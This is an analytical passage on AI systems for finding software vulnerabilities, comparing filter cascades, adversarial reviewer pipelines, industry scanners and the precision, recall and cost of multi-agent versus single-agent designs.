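Maintainers can start to ignore reports when too many are false. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed its bug bounty, which paid for reported flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Systems meant for real software therefore put each suspected flaw through several checks before reporting it.

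### TitanCA's four modules

Researchers at Singapore Management University built TitanCA with GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. When a developer pushes a change to a repository, TitanCA extracts the changed functions and passes them through up to four modules:

1. *The Matcher* looks for copies of known flaws. It turns each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar code close together, and searches a database of known vulnerable functions for near neighbours. An LLM then judges whether the two share a flaw or only look alike. TitanCA flags a confirmed match at once and skips the other modules. Everything else goes on.
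2. *The Filter* is R2Vul, a model that its makers trained on pairs of explanations for the same code. In each pair, one explanation supports the correct label and the other sounds plausible but does not. R2Vul gives each function a confidence score, and code below a threshold leaves the pipeline as safe.
3. *The Inspector* is VulTrial, the mock trial. Its security researcher also receives evidence from the earlier modules. When TitanCA scans open-source software, the trial's verdict is final.
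4. *The Adapter* runs only inside the client organisation, where it receives the code that VulTrial still flags. It also studies the false alarms from a first deployment, looks for recurring mistakes and fine-tunes the detection models on them.

The Filter and the Inspector form a filter cascade, in which only suspected code goes on. The Matcher instead flags code that looks vulnerable, and that code skips the later modules. If the Matcher catches a share *m* of all flaws, and the Filter and Inspector keep shares *r*₂ and *r*₃ of the flaws that reach them, TitanCA's recall on open-source code is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*₂*r*₃. The Matcher can therefore only raise recall. However, no later module checks its false alarms, which is a risk because a repaired function looks much like the vulnerable one it came from.

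### How recall multiplies

A flaw reaches the end of a filter cascade only if every stage keeps it. If stage *i* keeps a share *r*ᵢ of the real flaws that reach it, the recall of the whole cascade is *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ. Four stages that each keep 90% of the real flaws together keep 0.9⁴, or 66%. To keep 90% overall, each stage would have to keep 97.4%.

False alarms shrink in the same way, which is why anyone accepts the loss. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and that each stage keeps 90% of the flaws and lets through 30% of the safe code:

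| After stage | Real flaws left | False alarms left | False alarms per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 1 | 90 | 2,970 | 33 |
| 2 | 81 | 891 | 11 |
| 3 | 73 | 267 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 66 | 80 | 1.2 |

These figures use each stage's rates on the code that reaches it. Researchers usually measure each stage separately on a full test set, and multiplying those rates is correct only if the stages make independent mistakes. If all four miss the same subtle flaws, recall stays near 90%. But stages that agree so closely would probably also pass the same false alarms, so the later ones would add little.

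Each stage divides the number of false alarms per real flaw by the ratio of its recall to its false positive rate. That ratio is 3 in the table. *TitanCA* gives stage-level figures only for the Filter. Adjusting the Filter's confidence score cut its false positive rate from 28% to 20% while recall stayed above 77%, a ratio of about 3.9. The false positive rate stayed at 20% when safe functions outnumbered vulnerable ones by ten to one. With GPT-4o on PrimeVul, VulTrial had a recall of 59.8% and a false positive rate of 52.6%, a ratio of only 1.14.

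Chaining those figures gives a rough estimate of what VulTrial adds. Out of 10,000 functions with 100 flaws, the Filter would pass 77 real flaws and 1,980 false alarms, about 26 false alarms per flaw. VulTrial would then leave 46 flaws and 1,041 false alarms, about 23 per flaw. It would nearly halve the number of functions to review, but it would lose two fifths of the flaws the Filter passed and only slightly lower the ratio of false alarms to flaws. VulTrial may do better than this on ordinary safe code.

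The order of the stages mainly affects cost. If no stage uses another's output, the same functions survive in any order, because each must pass every check. The TitanCA team first ran the Filter and the Inspector side by side, found this wasteful, and moved the cheap Filter to the front. VulTrial cost 3.7 cents per function on PrimeVul. At that rate, holding a mock trial for all 10,000 functions would cost about $368, compared with about $76 for only the 2,057 that the Filter passes.

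Suppose stages *a* and *b* cost *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ per function and pass shares *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ of the functions they review. Running *a* first costs *c*ₐ + *s*ₐ*c*ᵦ per function, and running *b* first costs *c*ᵦ + *s*ᵦ*c*ₐ. Stage *a* should go first when it costs less per function removed, which means *c*ₐ/(1 − *s*ₐ) is smaller than *c*ᵦ/(1 − *s*ᵦ).

### What TitanCA found

By March 2026, TitanCA had analysed code from over 127,000 GitHub repositories and found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which the developers confirmed and fixed. CVEs had been assigned to 118 of them. The team rates 35% of the flaws as critical and 91% as easy to exploit once known.

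The 203 confirmations are a substantial yield, but the team does not report how many alerts it sent to get them, so TitanCA's precision is unknown. It also doesn't report which module flagged which flaw, so each module's contribution is unclear. The Matcher may have found many of them by recognising copies of old flaws, and those functions would never have reached VulTrial. The team says its arrangement of agents beat single models and conventional static analysers, but it gives no figures for either comparison. Its first attempt, a single fine-tuned model, had reasonable recall but raised more false alarms than anyone could handle.

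The TitanCA team's most useful lesson is that developers drop a correct warning when they see that the model's reason for it is irrelevant. The team argues that this can do more damage than a plainly wrong prediction. The developer is in effect another stage of the cascade, with a recall of its own that yes-or-no tests such as PrimeVul do not measure. Most of iAudit's explanations missed the true cause, so developers might well discard many of its correct alerts. The TitanCA team reports that R2Vul's training led developers to drop fewer valid alerts, but does not say by how much.

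The team also scores its work with F0.3 instead of F1, because it considers false alarms the worse mistake. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F0.3 = 1.09*PR* / (0.09*P* + *R*), which weights precision much more heavily than recall. This choice can reverse a ranking. On the TreeVul_Ext functions, ConColl had a much higher F1 than a single GPT-3.5 call, but the single call scored higher on F0.3, calculated from the same counts, at about 70% to ConColl's 60%.

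### Reviewers who must disprove the claim

TitanCA anchors one module on another. Agarwal designed Refute-or-Promote, also published in April 2026, around the opposite worry, that agents tend to agree after reading each other's arguments. Its reviewers therefore start with as little of the earlier discussion as possible, and some only try to prove that the candidate is not a vulnerability.

Before the search begins, agents list past flaws in the project and in similar ones, along with the parts of the code that developers changed most over the past year. Three or more *hunters* then look for candidates in parallel. Each gets different background material and a different part of the code, and has to say why its own candidate might not be exploitable. Once a few candidates have been through review, the hunters learn which ones survived and why. The candidates then pass through four stages:

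- *Stage A.* One agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability, and two others try to refute it. The two see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. A refutation must rest on the code, and a single good one is enough to reject the candidate.
- *Stage B.* Two advocates face three opponents. One opponent reads everything so far, another reads only the claim, and a third, running on a stronger model, gets a selective summary.
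- *Stage C.* Agents try to confirm the flaw by running the software, on rented cloud machines if necessary. Opponents also challenge the severity rating, and they lowered it in eight of nine cases.
- *Stage D.* A critic from another company's model family gets a short summary and judges the candidate afresh.

An opponent in Refute-or-Promote cannot concede an accusation, whereas VulTrial's code author can and often does.

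The last stage addresses mistakes that come from shared training. Agarwal cites Kim and others, who found that when two LLMs are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. Most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, while the outside critic ran on OpenAI's Codex. In one project, the critic found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and three bugs that those agents had missed. Over the whole campaign, it rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages.

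### Thirty-one days and seven targets

The campaign lasted 31 days and covered seven targets, including cryptographic libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. The reviewers rejected about 135 of about 171 security candidates (79%), leaving about 36. Agarwal had finished developing the procedure before starting on lcms2 (colour management) and wolfSSL (encryption), and across those two projects the reviewers rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

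Stage A rejected about 63% of candidates, and Stage B rejected about 42% of the rest. Those shares amount to about 108 and 27 candidates, or 135 in total, which leaves no rejections for the later stages, even though the outside critic alone rejected about five. The split is approximate because Agarwal sorted the rejections into stages afterwards, without a second rater, and the counts combine several waves of searching.

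The paper lists its results as "36+" outcomes:

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
| CVEs | 4 |
| Accepted security fixes without a CVE | 8 |
| Compliance problems in a cryptographic standard, not yet public | 1 or more |
| Errors in written specifications, mainly the C++ standard | 20 or more |
| Compiler bugs | 3 |

This total matches the 36 surviving security candidates only by coincidence, since it includes the C++ work, which Agarwal counted separately. Only about 13 of the outcomes concern security flaws in software, so outsiders had accepted at least a third of the surviving security candidates when the paper appeared. Maintainers were still reviewing some of the others, so the final precision could be much higher.

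The rejection rate does not measure accuracy either, since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. Measuring accuracy would require knowing how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real, which nobody checked. At least one was real, an integer overflow in lcms2 that the reviewers unanimously rejected because triggering it seemed to need an impractically large file. Agarwal overrode them and assigned another agent to look for a smaller file. The agent found one, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

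### A flaw that ten reviewers confirmed

The most instructive failure involved OpenSSL, the encryption library that secures much of the internet. The agents reported a *padding oracle*. Some encryption schemes add padding in a fixed format to a secret before encrypting it. If a program's replies reveal whether a message decrypts to valid padding, an attacker can work out the secret by sending many altered messages.

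Agarwal had deployed more than 80 agents on OpenSSL. Ten of them, including one on a stronger model, reviewed this finding, and all confirmed it. Then a separate agent that had not seen the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two used wrong keys, and the program returned identical values for both, so an attacker would learn nothing from the reply.

All the reviewers had assumed that valid padding means the program has recovered the real key. This is true for the original message, but an altered message that happens to have valid padding yields a wrong key, which fails a later check just as invalid padding does. If ten independent reviewers each had a 40% chance of accepting a false claim, all ten would accept it about once in 10,000 tries. The unanimous verdict is therefore far better evidence of a shared assumption than of a real flaw.

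After this, Agarwal made the test run in Stage C mandatory, but a candidate with a strong argument and no successful test can still go on to Stage D with a warning. A second search of OpenSSL under the new rules produced a CVE.

Tests can also mislead. In wolfSSL, an agent's test program appeared to confirm a leak of secret data, but the program had detected a value it had computed itself. A failed test is weak evidence that code is safe, since the agent may have built the wrong input, as the overflow in lcms2 shows.

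The paper's evidence for its method is a sequence of campaigns. The first search of OpenSSL used more than 80 agents and found nothing that earned a CVE, while a later version of the method used about 15 agents on libfuse, a file-system library, and earned two. But more than 80 agents also found nothing in Chrome, a much more heavily tested program. Agarwal says the choice of targets, the operator's growing experience and the changing rules could each explain the difference. One person with security expertise ran everything, nobody has repeated it, and there was no test with any stage removed. Agarwal also chose the targets, overruled wrong rejections and wrote 56 rules based on the failures on OpenSSL, and states that the agents found no vulnerability autonomously. The campaign's $250 cost excludes all of that labour.

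### Big Sleep: one agent and a debugger

The large AI companies also separate finding a flaw from confirming it, and they rely heavily on running the code. Google Project Zero (2024), a security research team, described an early case from Big Sleep, an agent it developed with Google DeepMind. The agent received a recent change to the database engine SQLite and looked for related problems the change had not fixed. It could browse the code and run the program in a debugger, and it reported a flaw only after making the program crash.

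The flaw resembles the one in `read_entry`. SQLite uses −1 as a special column number, but one function didn't allow for it, so the program wrote to memory before the start of an array. The agent's first theory was vague, and its first test failed because it depended on a component that wasn't installed. After the crash, the agent explained the cause correctly. The test run corrected the agent's reasoning as well as checking for a false alarm.

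The team then tried to find the same bug by *fuzzing*, which means running the program on large numbers of generated inputs, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. A Google spokesperson later told Dataconomy that the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself and that a human expert checks it before Google reports it (*Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, 2025). Neither account gives a false-alarm rate.

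### Project Glasswing: finders, a checker and outside firms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects use Claude Mythos Preview for defence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple process in which the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest rated. They read the code, run the program to test their suspicions and write a report if they find something. A final agent receives the report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting".

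That last agent is a critic much like the one in GPTLens, but somebody has usually run the code before it reads the report. Most of the bugs corrupt memory, which a tool called AddressSanitizer reliably detects while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Claude model had found in this way, and all of them were real. Logic flaws, such as a missing permission check, rarely cause a crash, so this kind of proof works for only some vulnerabilities.

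Cloudflare built a longer pipeline around the same model for more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about fifty hunters working at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. An independent agent with a different prompt then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. This agent cannot report findings of its own, which matters because agents that filter warnings can drift into looking for other problems, as some did in *Sifting the Noise*.

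A further stage checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside the system, and Cloudflare calls this the stage that matters most. This stage targets the mistake behind most of CREED's false alarms. Cloudflare says that a second agent set up to disagree works much better than telling one agent to be careful, but it publishes no figures to support this.

People at six outside security firms do the final check in Anthropic's own programme. They reproduce findings, judge whether they are real and write the reports to maintainers. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Claude had rated as high or critical severity. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

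Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard. On 2 November it showed 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth, and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. Anthropic sends the firms the most serious candidates first, so this rate may not hold for the rest. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629.

Human review had become the cascade's bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who have asked for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without the firms checking them.

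### What counts as a real finding

For the 94.2% figure, Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if it judges that the bug exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside what the project promises to protect against. Maintainers may apply a stricter standard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports that OSS Scanner had sent to curl. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet ruled on the other nine. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 reports they had ruled on.

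The gap is wide, but curl is a hard case. Its code has already had heavy scrutiny, so few flaws remain, which lowers any detector's precision. A report that the maintainers rejected as a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also argues that about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings cast doubt on the 94.2%. The duplicates don't contradict that figure, since Anthropic's definition includes them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, likewise concluded that only part of VulnCheck's criticism is valid.

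The models' judgement is most clearly off on severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of published findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. Carlini and colleagues reported much closer agreement in April, when outside experts gave exactly Claude's rating to 89% of 198 findings. Those experts worked for Anthropic, whereas maintainers know how people use their software, which may explain some of the difference.

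### Codex Security

OpenAI's system first writes a *threat model*, a description of what a project does, what it trusts and where it is exposed, which the project's team can edit. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the system then uses this description to search for flaws, tries to reproduce them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and proposes fixes. It attaches the test results to each finding as evidence. According to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*, it also logs suspected flaws that failed the test so that developers can check whether any are real, which most of the filter cascades described here do not allow.

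During the trial phase, false positive rates fell by more than 50% and exaggerated severity ratings by more than 90%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the first figure could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 6% to 3%. In 30 days the system scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Critical findings appeared in under 0.1% of changes, which could mean that the system produces little noise, as OpenAI suggests, or that it missed most critical flaws.

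The published figures for these systems are therefore hard to compare:

| System | Last check before a report | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | crash, then a human expert | none |
| Anthropic, reviewed findings | outside firm reproduces the bug | 94.2% of findings real (November) |
| OSS Scanner on curl | the model's own checks | 6 of 25 decided reports were vulnerabilities |
| Cloudflare | opposing agent, then a reachability check | none |
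| Codex Security | sandbox test where possible | false positives down by more than half |

Recall figures are even rarer, but *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to recall. The team ran several auditors on vulnerable versions of open-source projects, covering 371 serious flaws that became public between January and April 2026. Codex Security found 9.2% of the flaws, about 34, and produced a working demonstration for 13. An agent on the open model GLM-5.1 found 11.3%, using an audit procedure that other agents had written and revised over 813 older cases.

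Each repository contains an unknown number of flaws, but the test gives credit only for finding one known flaw. The 9.2% therefore measures how often the tool finds one particular flaw that people considered serious. It could be low even if nearly all the flaws the tool reports are real.

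## Matched budgets: is it the structure or the spending?

Most of the systems described so far outperform a single model call, but they use several times as much compute. VulTrial makes four calls per function, ReasonVul makes up to nine, and VulAgent generates more than twice as many tokens as VulTrial. A single model also tends to improve when it can reason for longer or answer several times. A fair comparison for a debate is therefore a single model given the same amount of compute, but papers on vulnerability detection rarely include one.

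### What a fair rival looks like

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out rules for such comparisons. Let *A* be the accuracy of a multi-agent system and *G* the accuracy of one call. Let *F* be the best accuracy possible on the system's budget if no agent reads another's output. Then

*A* − *G* = (*A* − *F*) + (*F* − *G*)

Only the first part comes from communication; the second comes from the extra computation. *F* allows voting, even among different models, because voters don't need to read each other's answers.

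Nobody knows *F* exactly, since somebody might always find a better way to spend the budget. But if even one baseline does at least as well as the system without spending more, communication has gained nothing. To show a gain, the system has to beat a baseline that spends at least as much, and this shows a gain only over that baseline.

In Liu and Böhme's test of 50 recent flaws, a single step-by-step call got more pairs right than VulTrial's mock trial and used less than a sixth of the tokens. The trial did shorten the list of findings. Six single calls would have used about as many tokens as the trial, but nobody tested whether keeping only the findings that recur among them would shorten the list as well.

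ReasonVul's case is less clear. Its debate beat a vote on the same agents' first answers by about seven points, but it also used roughly twice as many calls. *PACE* includes a formula for the number of independent answers that cost as much as a debate. With *K* agents, *T* rounds (counting the first answers) and answers that make up a share *r* of a call's tokens, the number is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

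The second term accounts for reading the other agents' messages. For three agents and three rounds, with *r* at one third, the total is 9 + 4, or 13 answers. For a function that ReasonVul debates to the end, the fair comparison is therefore a vote among about 13 answers, or slightly more because ReasonVul's agents also reread their own earlier answers.

A larger vote might not help much on PrimeVul, though. A vote removes only the errors that vary from run to run, and a model biased towards flagging code will do so in most runs. The near-chance scores that Cichoń and Dmitruk measured were already majority votes over three answers, and longer reasoning did not make Liu and Gao's DeepSeek model more accurate either. If extra computation helps a single model so little on this test, it is less likely to explain ReasonVul's lead by itself.

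### Repeating a scan

Repetition matters more when an agent searches a whole program, because each run can turn up different flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave the same results in all three of its runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten scans of the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, with identical settings. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together they produced 243 different findings, of which only 56 appeared every time, and three scans covered about three quarters of the total on average. Some of these findings are probably false, so recall did not necessarily grow as fast as the number of findings.

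The largest study of this instability is *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, which Simecek, Čadek and Buran presented in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. All three work for AISLE, which sells an AI vulnerability scanner. They had each of 50 models examine each of 50 public CVEs ten times, for a total of 25,000 trials.

If each run finds a given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, repeated runs follow the same formula as an auditor's repeated claims, and *n* of them find the flaw at least once with probability

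1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a *p* of 20%, five runs find the flaw 67% of the time, and eleven runs just over 90%.

Real runs fall short of this because *p* is an average. A model that finds flaws of a certain difficulty 20% of the time may find some of them in nearly every run and others almost never. Repeated scans quickly find the first group but rarely find the second. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*, meaning that the number of successes per flaw varies more than it would if every flaw had the same chance.

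A *beta-binomial* model captures this with one extra number, κ (kappa). It assumes that each combination of model and flaw has its own hidden probability, which varies around the average *p*. The simple formula works when κ is large, because these probabilities all lie close to *p*, but when κ is small they spread towards 0 and 1. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that adding κ greatly improved the fit on a mathematics contest and a test of tool use. The ranking of the models barely changed, but the usual methods had understated the uncertainty in their scores.

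With α = κ*p* and β = κ(1 − *p*), the chance of at least one success in *n* runs, as given in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), is

1 − β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

Each fraction is the chance of one more miss after the misses so far. *Silent Failures* puts κ at about 6.8. With that value and a *p* of 20%, the next run has a 17% chance of success after one miss and an 8% chance after ten. The runs don't influence each other, but each miss is evidence that this model tends to overlook the flaw.

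| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw if runs are independent | Chance with κ = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 90% |

Reaching 90% therefore takes 25 runs instead of 11. A second model can help because it has hidden probabilities of its own. If two models both average 20% and their hidden probabilities are unrelated, five runs of each find the flaw 82% of the time, compared with 75% for ten runs of one.

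### Forty-one dollars against one

In *Silent Failures*, the strongest model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 CVEs per run. Simecek, Čadek and Buran then asked what it would cost to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more. Repeated runs of the strongest model reached that target for $41, while a mix of cheap models reached it for less than $1.

If the strongest model had the same 53.4% chance on every CVE and its runs were independent, four runs would be enough. Overdispersion with κ at 6.8 raises that to five, and differences in difficulty between the CVEs raise it further. The models in the mix cost less per run, and some may easily find a flaw that the strongest model keeps missing.

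The gap also depends heavily on which CVEs are in the test. Simecek, Čadek and Buran deliberately chose 50 flaws that models find in some runs and miss in others. Repeated scanning helps most with these flaws. The test leaves out flaws that every run finds and flaws that no run finds, where repeated scans add cost without finding more. The target also doesn't include false alarms, and a mix of models produces the false alarms of all its members.

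Models can find unselected flaws much more consistently. The security company Snyk ran several models five times on small JavaScript programs for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the 158 known flaws that the models matched, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs, compared with only 14% of the other reports. Snyk's list of known flaws comes from its own static analyser, so it may favour flaws that are easy to recognise, and some of the other reports may be real flaws. Still, running the auditor several times and keeping the flaws that recur may be a cheap substitute for a critic.

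Repeated runs help little with other flaws, because a model has almost no chance of finding them in any one run. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers two flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Three flagship models and two open ones all missed them unless the prompt included very revealing hints. Five models are a small sample, and Semgrep has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a static analyser.

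### A less selective test

AISLE's researchers later built *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark without the filter for unstable detection. It contains 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The researchers gave ten small or inexpensive models the files that contained each flaw and ran each model four times, with and without a generated briefing on the code. A judge model counted a flaw as found only if the report matched its location, cause, attack condition and impact.

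There were 21 CVEs that every model found with the briefing and 11 that none found, nine of them in C code. Running a model four times instead of once found 12 to 20 more CVEs. Four runs of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 CVEs for $128, while twelve runs divided among three cheaper models found 70 for $66. Mixing models roughly halved the cost here, but cut it more than fortyfold in *Silent Failures*.

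In the benchmark, running each of the four best models once found an expected 68 CVEs, three more than running the best model four times. Using different models therefore helped a little, but most of the saving came from cheaper models.

*HoF-Bench* also comes closest to testing review layers on current models. Three reviewers examine each finding in turn, each reading the earlier reviews, and an arbiter then decides from the code. Simecek and colleagues replayed the stored reviews to estimate the result with only the first reviewer. Over all models and both settings, the full procedure raised successes from 974 to 1,007, or about 1.7 more CVEs per model. Repeating the scan had added roughly ten times as many, although review and arbitration accounted for most of the API cost.

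That comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because their main job is to remove false alarms. All the CVEs are real and nobody checked the unmatched findings, so the benchmark cannot measure how well they did that job. The full procedure also rejected 645 findings that a shorter review would have let through, and 70 of them were the CVE in question.

### Forty-five agents on fifteen projects

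Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents on separate virtual machines, all given the same prompt, searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. An arbiter agent then decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran the method it uses in Project Glasswing, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

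| Claude Mythos Preview | Tokens | Vulnerabilities found | Tokens per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 6.5 million | 21 | 310,000 |
| Coordinating group | 27 million | 266 | 102,000 |

The group spent about four times as many tokens and found almost thirteen times as many flaws. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the group's findings were outside those directories. Anthropic says the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw within the core directories.

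So the group's advantage may come largely from being free to choose where to look. Testing this would take a run of 45 agents with the same freedom and no forum, which Anthropic doesn't report. Without a forum to divide the work, those agents might all have searched the same promising file. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their copy of a project the same name. Anthropic also reports that the group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects such groups to beat uncoordinated search in the future.

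The group also found 12 of the independent agents' findings, more than half of them, and adding the independent agents' results to the group's raises the total only from 266 to 275. Anthropic takes the overlap as a sign that the two methods complement each other, which is a generous reading.

A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, so the model probably mattered at least as much as the forum. An agent also decided which findings counted, and some of the 266 findings may not be real.

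### Ten pipelines

*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten arrangements, from a single model to votes, cross-checks and a chain of debate. Most of the study concerns writing secure code. It measures detection only for single models and for votes among four older models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-7B.

The best single model had an F1 of about 0.35. Majority and weighted votes reached 0.36 to 0.37, with a precision of about 51%, which implies a recall of about 28%. Union voting raised recall to 42% but cut precision to 16%, and unanimous voting missed most of the flaws. A gain of one or two hundredths in F1 on about a hundred code samples doesn't support Sabir and colleagues' conclusion that voting markedly improves detection. Every method did badly on integer overflows, out-of-bounds writes and null pointers, probably because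 all the models were weak on them.

The measure was how often the resulting code passed CodeQL, a static analyser. On one set of tasks, 69% of the code passed after a debate, compared with 61% when one model checked and repaired the code, and 71% when models cross-checked each other. On the other set, 78% passed after a debate, which was no better than the rate for unchecked code.

Pipelines that used CodeQL as a filter did much better, reaching 99% in the best case. But CodeQL was also used to score the final output, so these pipelines were filtering with the same test that graded them. The budgets also differed, from less than $0.10 per sample for the simplest pipelines to about $0.35 for the most elaborate.

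### Debate at equal budgets on other tasks

The best-controlled comparisons come from outside security, and none of the studies in this subsection tests vulnerability detection. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used questions whose answers combine several facts. They gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In the debate, two agents answered, criticised each other and passed the result to an aggregator. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer, much as a GPTLens critic does. These are the average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

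| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate was clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela say neither approach produces useful reasoning. At the largest budgets, the differences nearly disappear. Debate was often the best design for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, but the token limit controls Gemini models only loosely. A single call often stops well short of the limit, while several calls together write more visible reasoning.

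They argue from theory that a single agent with all the material, using it perfectly, can do at least as well as any team that works from summaries. Agents communicate through messages, and a message is a summary of what its writer knew. By the data processing inequality, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

Real models don't use long or messy material perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random words, the single agent still did better than a team working in sequence. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Deleting tokens gave the team no such advantage, so structure seems to help most when the material is misleading. Teams may therefore help audit large repositories, where most of the code has nothing to do with the flaw, but the result gives little support to a debate over one short function.

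*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving the single agent and the teams the same total number of steps. The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator raised accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when agents worked separately. On real software bugs, the closest of the six tasks to auditing, all four teams did slightly worse than the single agent.

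Kim and colleagues also found that teams usually stopped helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. A better agent leaves fewer errors to fix, but the coordination overhead remains. This threshold is hard to apply to PrimeVul because it favors a single agent if the score is accuracy, where guessing already gets 50%, but a team if the score is the share of pairs a model gets right, which is far below 45% for single models.

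The threshold may not hold for every kind of task either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested it on customer service, where a single agent did better at every level of ability and cost much less. However, only two of the settings were clearly below 45%, and replacing the simulated customer turned one tie into a ten-point win for the multi-agent team.

*PACE*, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, reanalyses nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single call and the study also reported a baseline in which a single model answered several times. In 53 of these comparisons, the team did not beat that stronger baseline. The other 70 don't prove that communication helped, because many of the baselines still used a smaller budget than the team. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so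 the proportion of wins that disappeared may not be typical of the field.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on difficult exam questions. The debate used 19,571 tokens per question and got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 independent answers used 13,982 tokens and got about 58% right, a difference within the margin of error. The debate ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

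### Where structure has a case

*PACE* lists three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy. The first is that the agents hold different evidence. VulTrial's agents don't, so their exchange is at best a good use of computation that could instead go to longer reasoning by one agent. ReasonVul's agents have different reference material, and agents that search separate parts of a repository do hold different evidence.

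Even when agents hold different evidence, they have to share it. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents each held part of the evidence, and debate found the right answer only 18% of the time. One agent with all the evidence found it 92.5% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. Newer models share evidence better. When Anthropic split facts among four agents, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, against 17% to 36% for Anthropic's other models, but a single agent with all the facts was still close to 100%.

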